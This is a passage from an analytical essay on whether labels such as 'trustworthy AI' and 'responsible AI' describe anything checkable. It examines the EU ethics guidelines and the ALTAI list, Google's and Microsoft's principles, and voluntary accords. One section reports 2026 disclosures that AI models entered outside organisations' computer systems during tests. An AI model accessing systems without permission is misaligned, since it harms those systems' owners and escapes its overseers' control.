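2. technical robustness and safety (developers guard against risks in advance)
3. privacy and data governance (personal data stay protected for as long as the system exists)
4. transparency (the data, the system and the business model behind it are open to view)
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (the system avoids unfair bias)
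6. societal and environmental well-being (developers take account of the wider society and of nature)
7. accountability (somebody answers for the system and its results)

The draft had ten requirements. The group merged eight of them into four pairs (safety with robustness, for example), kept transparency and accountability, and added societal and environmental well-being.

Some of these requirements concern the machine and others can only concern people. In the draft, trust in AI included trust in the technology, in the rules that govern it, and in how companies and governments run it. A group of Swiss researchers and the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch objected to this during the consultation. Loi, Gießler and colleagues asked in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* whether the AI or the people behind it were supposed to be trustworthy, and what the word added to "reliable"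 or "ethical". They also asked for examples of AI that is not trustworthy.

The final list addresses the first two points indirectly. A trustworthy system needs both robustness, which is a property of the system, and accountability, which only people and institutions can have. "Reliable" would cover robustness, the second requirement on the list, and perhaps nothing else. The history of the draft shows that the request for examples was harder to satisfy.

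### Human oversight, from principle to question

The requirement of human agency and oversight comes from the principle of respect for human autonomy. In the draft, people who deal with an AI system "must keep full and effective self-determination over themselves". The final guidelines add that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". These verbs describe fairly specific conduct, but "unjustifiably" makes the exclusion much less definite. Everyone opposes unjustified coercion, but a police force and its critics may agree about what a surveillance program does to people and still disagree about whether the principle forbids it.

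The requirement is more specific, because it comes with three ways people can oversee a system. With a "human in the loop", somebody can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and can decide not to use it at all. A hospital where a nurse confirms every ranking by a triage program has a human in the loop. An inspector could see which arrangement a hospital has by watching an ordinary shift.

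According to the group's draft, systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance. Oversight therefore varies by system, but the draft does not specify how much each level of autonomy requires.

The guidelines of April 2019 ended with a pilot version of the questions. The Commission's trial of this version, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, included fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. On 17 July 2020 the HLEG published the revised list as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It has 19 questions on human agency and oversight, counting an item with four options to tick as one. They can be sorted by what a developer has to report.

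| Kind of question | Number in ALTAI | Example | What could show an answer to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did somebody do something? | 11 | Have the people who oversee the system had specific training in how to do it? | Training records, or the overseers' own account |
| Does the system have a certain property? | 8 | Does it simulate social interaction? | An hour spent using it |
| Did somebody consider something? | 0 | None | Nothing in this part of the list |

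The sorting involves some judgement. The 11 questions about actions include two on whether users are told that a machine is answering them or that a result comes from an algorithm, and one on whether there is a "stop button". Counting these three as properties of the system would give eight actions and 11 properties, but such choices do not affect the zero.

In the pilot list, three questions on this requirement did ask what a developer had considered. One was whether the developer had considered telling users that a decision or piece of advice came from an algorithm. A company that discussed the idea and decided against it could truthfully have answered "yes". ALTAI asks instead whether users are "adequately made aware" of it, and the same company would have to answer "no". The new question is more descriptive, but ALTAI still asks what the developer considered in other places. Under robustness,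 for instance, it asks whether the developer considered different types of vulnerability to attack.

### Which answers could be false

An outsider with access to the hospital could easily check whether some of the 19 answers are false. If the manufacturer reports that staff can safely stop the triage program at any time, an inspector can ask a nurse to stop it. She can also find out whether anyone trained the nurses. These answers are fully checkable, because competent people would reach the same result whether they disliked automated triage or sold it.

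Many of the other questions can be checked, but the answers reveal little about the system. ALTAI asks whether the developer put in place "any procedure" to keep the system from inadvertently affecting human autonomy. A sentence in the user manual advising nurses to use their own judgement is arguably a procedure. Four of the questions about properties ask what the system "could" do, for example whether users could come to rely on it too much. A developer who answers "yes" is almost certain to be right, because it takes only one user who could, while a single nurse who has stopped checking the rankings would refute a "no".

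A few questions themselves contain evaluative words. Users should be "adequately" aware, attachment to a system should not be "disproportionate", and interference with people's decisions matters if it is "undesirable". Two inspectors who disagree about how much warning is adequate will give different answers on the same evidence. The security questions are more exact. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, whether the developer had testers attack it, and how long users will receive security updates. Inspectors could answer these by checking, for example, whether the certificate exists or whether the update period has expired.

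ALTAI has no pass mark, no question that a developer must answer in a particular way, and no rule for combining the answers. The group intended it for "flexible use", so organisations can pick the elements that seem relevant to their system and add others. In a disclaimer near the front, the members decline to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements. Because ALTAI is a self-assessment tool, outsiders would normally see the answers only if the organisation published them.

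The Commission has presented the list as something firmer than this. On its web page for the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, it called the list a "checklist" with "concrete steps for self-assessment". The website of the online version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, offers help in assessing whether a system "complies" with the requirements. The group had warned in its 2018 draft that trustworthy AI was not about ticking boxes. The warning is sensible advice for a developer, who may tick every box and still build something harmful, but it is less welcome to a buyer, who cannot learn much about a system from a list without boxes that count for or against it.

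The hypothetical triage program caught only 80 of the 100 urgent patients who spoke through an interpreter. If the nurses have had training and can overrule the program or switch it off, the manufacturer can still give good answers on oversight. It can also truthfully report that it monitors and documents the program's accuracy, because its records include the 20 missed patients. ALTAI also asks whether the developer has processes to ensure that users learn what accuracy to expect. A manufacturer that hid the weakness from the hospital could hardly answer "yes" to that honestly. So the questions can distinguish a manufacturer that disclosed the weakness from one that hid it, but they don't settle whether 80% is good enough.

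### When principles conflict

Somebody has to settle it, and the answer may require a choice between principles, because catching more of these patients may mean more false alarms. The draft admitted that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and recommended returning to the underlying rights and having an ethics expert on hand.

Loi and colleagues thought this inadequate, and showed that a single principle can also contain a conflict. The draft required that the good and bad effects of AI be "evenly distributed". Suppose a program helps decide which prisoners get parole, and women reoffend less often than men. An even distribution could mean that women and men have the same chance of release, or that they have the same chance among prisoners who would not reoffend. As Loi and colleagues point out, it has been mathematically proven that enforcing both reduces another kind of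 evenness, such as predictions that are equally likely to be right for each group. "Fair" does not describe the program until somebody has chosen among these meanings, and the draft gave no guidance on how to choose.

The final guidelines go somewhat further. They still offer no fixed solution, but developers should identify the interests at stake, weigh them on evidence rather than intuition, and document the decision. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be weighed against other interests. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form. This is the closest the guidelines come to a condition that a system could fail. That condition is demanding on paper, but the organisation that wants to build the system also judges whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

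Following the guidelines is also voluntary. The High-Level Expert Group on AI said in the draft that the text was not legally binding and was not an official Commission document. Although the guidelines cannot be enforced, some claims based on them can still be checked. For example, a company's claim that people can override its system is false if they cannot, whether or not anyone can fine the company for it.

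### The red lines

Examples of untrustworthy AI are missing from the guidelines, but the group had worked on some, according to members who spoke to the journalists Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines* (April 2019). Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

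According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, along with the word "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

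The group's membership makes the story plausible. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the 52 experts, or 26 including those from lobby associations, compared with four specialists in ethics and ten representatives of consumer and civil rights organisations. Loi and colleagues counted 24 from business, 17 academics, five from civil society and six others. The two counts probably classify some members differently, but business makes up close to half of the group in both. Still, the story rests on two witnesses who were unhappy with the result, and the number of business members doesn't prove what they did.

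The published texts confirm part of it. When the draft was published in December 2018, the relevant section was already titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". If it had earlier used the term "red lines", that term was removed before the public consultation began. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also acknowledged there that its members disagreed about how serious these concerns were, and asked the public for its views. The section then listed identification without consent, covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers such as artificial consciousness.

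A comparison of the two versions shows that the guidelines of April 2019 dropped a flat prohibition from the December draft's chapter on fundamental rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The prohibition did not quite fit the draft's own section on critical concerns, which described scoring as a danger "especially" if governments used it disproportionately or contrary to fundamental rights. The final version moved the critical concerns out of the chapter on principles and into a set of examples near the end, after the assessment list.

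These changes matter because a label's exclusions are its clearest descriptive content. People who admire a government's scoring system and people who detest it can agree that the government scores its citizens. If the guidelines exclude all such scoring, both groups can see that the system is not trustworthy in the guidelines' sense. If the guidelines exclude only disproportionate scoring, admirers will say the system is proportionate, and people will apply the label according to their opinion of the system. Excluding only scoring that violates fundamental rights is not much better, since such scoring is already forbidden.

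But a red line also has to define clearly what it prohibits. The draft itself noted that schools score pupils, and driving tests also score drivers. Loi and colleagues found "normative citizen scoring" entirely unclear and wanted an example. If the group had kept its prohibition, someone would still have had to decide whether a list of likely tax evaders counts as systematic scoring.

Metzinger told the journalists that the final document contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles". This is an overstatement, given what the guidelines say about human dignity. They also still contain at least one fairly sharp exclusion, that AI systems should not present themselves to users as human. The section on longer-term risks shrank to a short paragraph with a footnote, rather than disappearing completely as Klöver and Fanta wrote. They reported that Floridi and another member, the ethicist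 Virginia Dignum, had threatened to leave if the original warnings stayed in, so industry was not alone in wanting some of the concerns removed. Despite his disappointment, Metzinger called the guidelines the best document on the subject in the world so far.

### The case for general guidance

Defenders of the group can argue that critics looked for prohibitions in the wrong document. The Commission had asked for both ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations, and the group assigned questions of regulation to the recommendations. It wrote in the draft guidelines that they should neither replace regulation nor deter anyone from making it. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI, and the EU later prohibited some kinds of social scoring in its AI Act.

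This is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines are not binding, but a weaker one to the complaint about red lines, because a text can rule something out without having the force of law. A medical association can declare that no good doctor sleeps with a patient, whether or not doing so is a crime. The group could likewise have declared that no trustworthy AI system scores whole populations, and left penalties to legislators.

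The other defence is that the guidance has to be general because AI is so varied. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, describes AI systems as a range of different yet related applications. In the draft's own example, a program that recommends songs does not call for the same precautions as one that recommends a medical treatment. The group therefore wanted organisations to adapt the assessment list to each use. It drew on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who separates specifying a value from operationalising it, to move from values to practice.

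The consultation gave some support to this defence. In its draft, the group wanted people to have a right to opt out of being scored, even in a limited field. Loi and colleagues asked whether a spammer could then opt out of the scoring that spam filters depend on and still send his emails. They also doubted that a person with a criminal record should be able to opt out when the police lawfully use an algorithm to narrow a list of suspects. Rules precise enough to check can easily be wrong, so the group had good reason to be cautious about writing many of them for a technology used in hospitals, banks and music apps.

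However, the argument shows only that somebody must fill in the details for each context, not that the developer should. The group could have set thresholds for a few important uses, such as medical diagnosis or the selection of job applicants, and left the rest open. It seems to have intended something like this, since it promised assessment lists for selected uses in the draft. ALTAI, which appeared 19 months later, is still one general list. If a hospital and a manufacturer fill in the details differently, they can disagree about whether the same program is trustworthy without either misreading the guidelines.

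### The four questions put to the label

How much "trustworthy" describes therefore depends on whether a speaker uses the label alone, says that a system meets the seven requirements, or says that an organisation has assessed it with ALTAI.

| Question | "Trustworthy" alone | With the seven requirements | With ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it rule out? | Nothing definite | Some systems, such as one that nobody oversees or one that poses as human | False answers, but no system |
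| Can people who disagree about merits agree whether it applies? | Only if they share a reading of the word | Often on oversight, seldom on fairness or social well-being | On many single answers, but there is no overall result |
| Could another word of praise replace it without loss? | Yes | No, unless the list came with it | No |
| Can one apply it and withhold approval? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence about the label by itself is the prose of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Within a few paragraphs of the draft's summary, the group hoped that Europe would lead in "secure and ethical AI", recommended a "human-centric approach", and looked forward to "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". A reader could swap these phrases without noticing any difference. The group also wrote of developing "a unique brand of AI", which recalls Lewis's remark about the selling quality of words.

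"Trustworthy" describes much more once the seven requirements are attached. The definition is persuasive in Stevenson's sense, but anyone can read the criteria and accept that a system meets them without approving of it. A critic could concede that a system for recognising faces in railway stations is lawful, secure, accurate for every group and under constant human supervision, and still think that nobody should install it. She and the operator would then disagree about whether these are the right criteria. The weakness is that several requirements, especially fairness, contain evaluative words that exclude nothing until someone chooses what they mean.

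Unlike the label or the requirements, ALTAI produces answers about a particular system that could be false. But "assessed with ALTAI" mostly means that an organisation went through a list of questions, or the parts it considered relevant, and wrote something down. A careful developer learns a great deal from this. A customer who knows only that the developer did it cannot tell whether the answers were good, and the disclaimer shows that the HLEG would not conclude that they were.

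## What companies commit to when they call their AI responsible

The EU guidelines left most of the details to developers, and the largest developers have written their own principles, standards and annual reports. They usually call their AI "responsible", a word with at least four senses in ordinary English. The hypothetical triage program missed 20 of the 100 urgent patients who spoke through an interpreter. If the engineers trained it on too few such patients, that gap was responsible for the misses, meaning it caused them. A nurse whose job is to reassess these patients is responsible for them, meaning she has a duty to them. A manufacturer that hid the weakness is responsible for hiding it, meaning it must answer to the hospital. A responsible engineer is a conscientious one, who would have tested the program on such patients before anyone sold it.

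"Responsible" is a compliment only when it means conscientious. In the other senses, a person can be responsible for a disaster they caused, a duty they neglected, or a failure they must answer for. Those senses are also easier to check, since an investigator can ask what caused the misses, whose job it was to catch them, and who has to explain them. Conscientiousness shows in conduct too, but people disagree about how much care is enough.

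Companies mostly use "responsible" to mean conscientious. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on how the company develops, releases and operates AI "responsibly", and its foreword calls responsible AI "not a one-time exercise but a continuous discipline". The other senses appear occasionally. Microsoft uses the sense of answering for something in its principle that "people should be accountable for AI systems", though it doesn't specify which people. It also writes of "shared responsibility" with its customers, meaning that customers have duties too.

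"Responsible" usually praises an organisation and the way it works, whereas "trustworthy" usually praises a product. Either kind of praise can be deserved without the other, since a careful manufacturer can sell a program that misses patients, and a careless one might sell a better program by luck.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents, 19 of them from companies. Sixty mentioned responsibility or accountability, but few defined either term, and they named different parties as responsible, including developers, designers and whole industries. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025), people generally define responsible AI as "using AI responsibly" in a way that helps society. That definition is circular, so the descriptive content has to come from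 the principles the paper lists: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. The HLEG put the same six principles under "trustworthy".

In *Companies committed to responsible AI*, Paul de Laat (2021) asked what companies had done about such principles. He found 24 that had committed themselves to them, on their websites or by joining the Partnership on AI. He judged that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps towards putting the principles into practice, mainly by developing software tools and giving them away. Because he relied on a web search, he would have missed any unpublished work by the other companies.

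### The applications Google would not pursue

Most of the seven objectives for AI that Google announced in June 2018 are not very concrete, although Google called them "concrete standards" and not "theoretical concepts". One is that AI should "be socially beneficial", and Google said it would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. Because this test depends on what Google believed, showing that a product had done more harm than good would not be enough to show that Google had failed it. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs six times in the text. Any company could promise systems that are "appropriately cautious" and subject to "appropriate human direction and control", because these phrases don't specify how much caution or control is required.

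Google's list of "AI applications we will not pursue" was more definite. It had four entries: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Some entries were firmer than others. The entry on overall harm still allowed Google to go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The entry on surveillance excluded nothing definite because it didn't name the norms.

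The entry on weapons was the clearest. Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It would still work with armed forces on such things as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. People who disagree about whether technology companies should arm democracies could usually agree on whether a contract was for a weapon. The promise was vague only in borderline cases, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage for soldiers who may or may not fire on them.

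Google had to apply the list at once because it already had a contract with the Pentagon, which an executive had just told employees the company would not renew. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (2018), Google expected to discuss with the Pentagon how to meet its remaining obligations without violating the new principles. This is good evidence that the list had descriptive content, since a promise to be socially beneficial wouldn't require such a discussion. Peter Asaro, who campaigned against autonomous weapons, said Google also had a business motive, because it needs people to trust it with their data. He may well be right, but that motive doesn't make the promise harder to check.

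On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its *AI Principles*, so someone who objects to a particular surveillance contract can no longer cite an entry on it. The principles now consist of bullet points under three headings, "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Some of the old material remains in a weaker form. In 2018 Google ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In 2025 it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with widely accepted principles of both, and also with "user goals" and "social responsibility".

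The word "responsible" and related words occur twice in the 2018 text and six times in the 2025 text, which is shorter. The praise became more frequent as the company dropped the exclusions. This is consistent with drift, but two documents from one company are far too few to establish it.

Two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that the G7 group of large democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and others had published common frameworks since 2018. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and called for like-minded companies and governments to work together on AI that, among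 other things, "supports national security".

In their post, Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the promises about weapons and surveillance. When AFP asked about them, a spokesperson pointed to the post, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Edward Markey complained about the omission in a letter to Google, published by his office. He wrote that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a commitment to "pursue AI responsibly", and he called this language vague.

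The argument from general-purpose technology has some force, because a company that sells a tool to millions of customers can't foresee every use. But it can still promise not to build weapons itself. Google's terms of service still forbid some uses, such as illegal ones, but they bind customers and so don't replace the 2018 list, which bound Google. The argument about democracies explains the change much better, and many people would accept it. Even so, readers of the new principles have to infer that "responsible" no longer excludes weapons.

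### A pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for handling the dangers of increasingly capable models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason for the change was competition, and Semafor titled its report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors, in which case pausing would not have protected anyone.

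The old pledge left some room for interpretation, because someone had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The new condition adds a judgement about the size of Anthropic's lead, which outsiders are badly placed to make. But the new policy also provides for Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and anyone can check whether a promised document has been published.

Neither Google nor Anthropic broke its promise by withdrawing it. Google had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. But a buyer, employee or government relying on either commitment would have needed to know how long it would last and how much notice the company would give before withdrawing it.

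Both companies drew criticism because people could name the commitments they had dropped. If Google had become somewhat less "appropriately cautious" in 2025, nobody outside the company could have noticed. A specific promise therefore exposes a company to more criticism when it changes its mind, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. The companies that most visibly abandoned commitments haven't necessarily behaved worst, since others may have had no definite commitments to abandon.

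### "True responsibility"

Google has also proposed a new meaning for the word. On its policy website, Google concedes that people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, but it sees responsibility as both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives. The foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the same point, and a later page adds: "True responsibility in the AI era goes beyond safeguards." On this view, Google must also use its size to help with society's most pressing problems. Its examples include flood forecasts and a program that screens for a form of blindness caused by diabetes.

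This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, including the characteristic word "true", but it has some merit. The triage program catches more urgent patients than nurses alone would, so a hospital that refuses to use it because of its faults may be acting irresponsibly. We don't call a doctor responsible just because he avoids harming patients in surgery by never operating.

The wider definition allows most of what the narrower one ruled out. Under the narrower definition, a company that releases a product with known dangers has to justify the release. Under the wider one, it can call the release responsible because of the product's benefits, but it could also have called a delay responsible because of the risks. The label fits either decision unless the company also states how much risk it will accept for how much benefit.

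### Microsoft's required documents

In 2022, Microsoft instead published some of its internal rules. It says its Responsible AI Standard breaks each broad principle into goals that teams "must strive to secure", and each goal into requirements, which are steps that teams must take.

Microsoft's accountability principle, for example, is that people should be accountable for AI systems. The goal is that all Microsoft AI systems "are assessed using Impact Assessments". The requirement is that a team complete an assessment early in development, typically when it defines what the product is for. The team must record the assessment on a template from the company's Office of Responsible AI and go through it with reviewers. Microsoft (2022) also published the template.

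Whatever her opinion of Microsoft or AI, an auditor with access to the files could show this to be false by finding one AI system that had no assessment, or whose assessment the team wrote the week before launch. "Early" is vague, but it clearly excludes an assessment written that late.

However, the requirement covers much less than the principle. A team that wrote in its assessment that a system will harm many people would still meet the requirement. Being accountable means having to answer for what happens, and an impact assessment, which is completed beforehand, does not settle who must answer or to whom. It does help with accountability, because a dated document makes it hard for a manager to claim later that nobody had thought of the problem.

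Other commitments from the same month are less strict. Microsoft (2022) announced that it needed to "carefully analyze" all AI systems that purport to infer people's emotions, which would still allow it to sell such a system after analysing it. The HLEG's pilot questions about what a developer had "considered" had the same weakness.

Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026 to keep up with new technology, uses, risks and laws, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The new version separates developers' duties from deployers' duties. It also separates core requirements, which always apply, from requirements for particular scenarios, such as systems that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft intends to update the requirements regularly, so a claim that a product meets the Standard is incomplete without a date.

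### What a year's report tells an outsider

According to Microsoft's September 2026 transparency report, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft also handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026 under its programme for "sensitive uses", meaning uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or human rights.

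Microsoft includes a system that decides who gets healthcare first among its examples of sensitive uses, so the triage program would have gone through this review if Microsoft had built it. Nearly 30% of the 450 cases were products for particular customers, and nearly 21% of those, or roughly 28 cases, were in healthcare and the life sciences. These figures show that reviewers looked at such systems, but not how many they stopped or changed, or whether they would have passed a program that misses a fifth of one group of urgent patients.

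Microsoft writes that it "conducted pre-release reviews for nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products", but elsewhere in the report, nearly 2,500 is the number of cases that teams submitted "to receive guidance from experts". Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and a tool then directs them to the requirements that apply. These descriptions may all refer to one procedure, but receiving guidance is not the same as passing a review. An auditor would have to ask what Microsoft counted before judging whether the number was right.

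The sentences below are a sample from both companies' texts, each with a judgement on whether a competent outsider with access to the evidence could find it false.

| Source | Commitment or claim | Checkable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, principles of 2018 | It will not design or deploy weapons | Yes, with borderline cases | A contract or a product could refute it |
| Google, principles of 2018 | No surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Hardly | Nobody has said which norms |
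| Google, principles of 2018 | Systems will be "appropriately cautious" | No | Google decides what is appropriate |
| Google, principles of 2025 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Only in part | An inspector could find that there was no oversight at all, but not that it was too little |
| Google, principles of 2025 | "Promoting privacy and security" | Hardly | Almost any effort counts as promoting |
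| Microsoft, principles | "People should be accountable for AI systems" | No | It is about what ought to happen, and names nobody |
| Microsoft, Standard of 2022 | Every AI system has an impact assessment | Yes | One system without an assessment would refute it |
| Microsoft, report of 2026 | 99% of employees completed a course on business conduct that covers responsible AI | Yes | Training records |
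| Microsoft, report of 2026 | Nearly 2,500 reviews in a year | Yes, once Microsoft says what it counted | Case records |
| Microsoft, report of 2026 | Responsible AI is "a continuous discipline" | No | It expresses an attitude |

The checkable sentences are mostly about what people at the company did, such as filling in a form, finishing a course or reviewing a product. This fits the observation that "responsible" praises a process. One exception is a promise in Google's 2026 report about how a product behaves, which anyone with the product can test in an afternoon. When Google's AI acts for a user in the Chrome browser, a person must confirm any purchase, social media post, or use of a password or other credential.

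Companies can report their results even though, as a defender could fairly say, nobody can guarantee results and an honest developer can promise only careful work. Hospitals count infections as well as the staff who have had hygiene training, and patients care more about the infections. A company report that gave the number of refusals alongside the number of reviews, or the number of faults that customers found afterwards, would be just as easy to check as one that gave only the number of reviews, and would reveal much more.

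### When models entered other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, incidents at several companies tested their commitments. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the systems of outside organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on a similar case involving its own models. People with opposite opinions about AI could agree that these incidents had happened and should not have.

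Both companies treated the events as failures, but neither appears to have described them as a breach of a published principle. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training and was going to rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training. Both companies acted responsibly in the sense that they answered for what they had done. Anthropic did so six months after dropping its pledge, when it no longer promised to pause.

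Corporate principles are usually worded in a way that makes it hard to say when a company has breached one. Suppose a company's AI model broke into somebody else's computers. If the company had adopted Google's 2025 principles, it would have promised "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes". To mitigate is to make less bad, so a harmful outcome is compatible with the promise, and the company could add that its testing had revealed the problem. Critics would have a better case under Microsoft's principles, which say that AI systems "should be secure and respect privacy", since a model that breaks into somebody else's computers hardly respects privacy. But "should" states an aim, and a company that misses an aim has not obviously broken a promise.

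The companies could have made a commitment specific enough to check, for instance that their models will not enter anyone's computer system without the owner's permission, in tests or in use. That statement would have been false in the summer of 2026, regardless of cause or intent, which may be why a careful lawyer would advise against it. Breaking into computers is usually illegal anyway, but a public principle would have obliged a company to say whether it had kept its word, without waiting for a prosecutor to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

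### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an outside auditor, and whether it has a board committee with members and meetings. "Internal controls" rules out much less, because every large company has some.

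The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). If one of the six never hires an auditor, a journalist can establish this and everyone can agree that the company broke its commitment, but nobody could use the accord to fine it or stop it from releasing a model. A company that lied to customers or investors about having an auditor might be in trouble under other laws. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord, and an overseer could at least embarrass a company in public.

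An external auditor also needs specific rules to audit against. She can check whether every system has an impact assessment, or whether a person must confirm each purchase. If the company's rules require only "appropriate" oversight, she has to decide for herself what is appropriate or accept the company's opinion.

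## Vague words as a means of agreement

If the White House accord had specified which internal controls a company needs, the six companies might not all have signed it. Committees and negotiators often choose a vague word for this reason, and the best defence of "trustworthy AI" is that people who disagree about AI can work together under it. Scholars have described several ways people cooperate without agreeing on everything. Three could apply to a policy label, and they differ in what people must have in common.

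### A word, a map or a decision

The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term "empty signifier" for a word that a movement leaves vague so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) gives "sustainability" as an example. Supporters of green growth want investment in energy-saving technology, while degrowth activists want people to consume much less energy. Both can campaign for a "sustainable future" as long as nobody spells out what that requires. Laclau thought the partners in such a coalition are never equal. One group comes to speak for all of them, which he and Chantal Mouffe called hegemony, and presents its own reading of the word as everybody's. It has to do this discreetly, because its allies may leave if they notice the word no longer covers their demands.

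Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in a 1989 article about a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. A boundary object is flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The groups don't need to agree on what it is for, or even consider themselves allies. The museum depended on professional biologists and amateur collectors, who were interested in the same animals for different reasons. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

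The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" (1995) for cases in which people settle what to do without settling why. They may agree to protect an endangered species even though one believes in duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and another hopes for new medicines. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. He thought this kind of agreement was useful for writing constitutions.

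| | What people share | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty signifier | A word, and a sense of being on the same side | What the word requires |
| Boundary object | A thing they all use, such as a map or a form | What each group uses it for |
| Incompletely theorised agreement, in its main form | A decision | The reasons for it |

Suppose a hospital's managers, nurses and lawyers agree that a nurse must reassess every patient who speaks to the hypothetical triage program through an interpreter. Whatever their reasons, they have made a decision, and an inspector can check whether the hospital follows it. If they agree only that the program should be trustworthy, they have not yet decided anything. Defenders of the label who appeal to Sunstein must therefore rely on the constitutional case. But countries with constitutions usually have courts that decide what the general words require,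 and the EU guidelines came with no such court.

### Four outlooks at one university

In *The epistemologies of trust* (April 2026), eight professors at George Washington University argue that trust is a boundary object. The paper grew out of conversations among the leaders of the university's institutes. The professors think people have failed to agree on a definition of "trustworthy AI" because they have different worldviews, not because technical work remains unfinished. They identify four worldviews: technocratic, relational, critical and pragmatic.

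All four could be useful to a hospital with the triage program. A technocrat would measure how many urgent patients it misses in each group. Someone with a relational view would ask how patients and nurses deal with the program and with each other, and a critic would ask who chose it and who can get rid of it. A pragmatist would spend a night in the emergency department and check its rankings. They could share results because they would all be studying the same program and records. But then the program and its records would serve the same purpose as the museum's map, and the four could manage without the word "trustworthy".

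The worldviews also conflict. According to *The epistemologies of trust*, Alexa Alice Joubin, one of the eight, argues that trust is a dynamic between a user and an application, not a simple property of a machine. If she is right, no test of the program alone could show that it is trustworthy, though technocrats hope to show this with such tests. The professors accept that such contradictions exist and recommend a pluralistic framework that acknowledges them.

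Published research does not give each outlook on trust equal attention. *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI, found that 66 concentrated on topics such as principles, technical distinctions and measurements, and left out the social setting in which people use a system. The other 16 treated trust as something people build and negotiate.

### Whether industry's reading dominates

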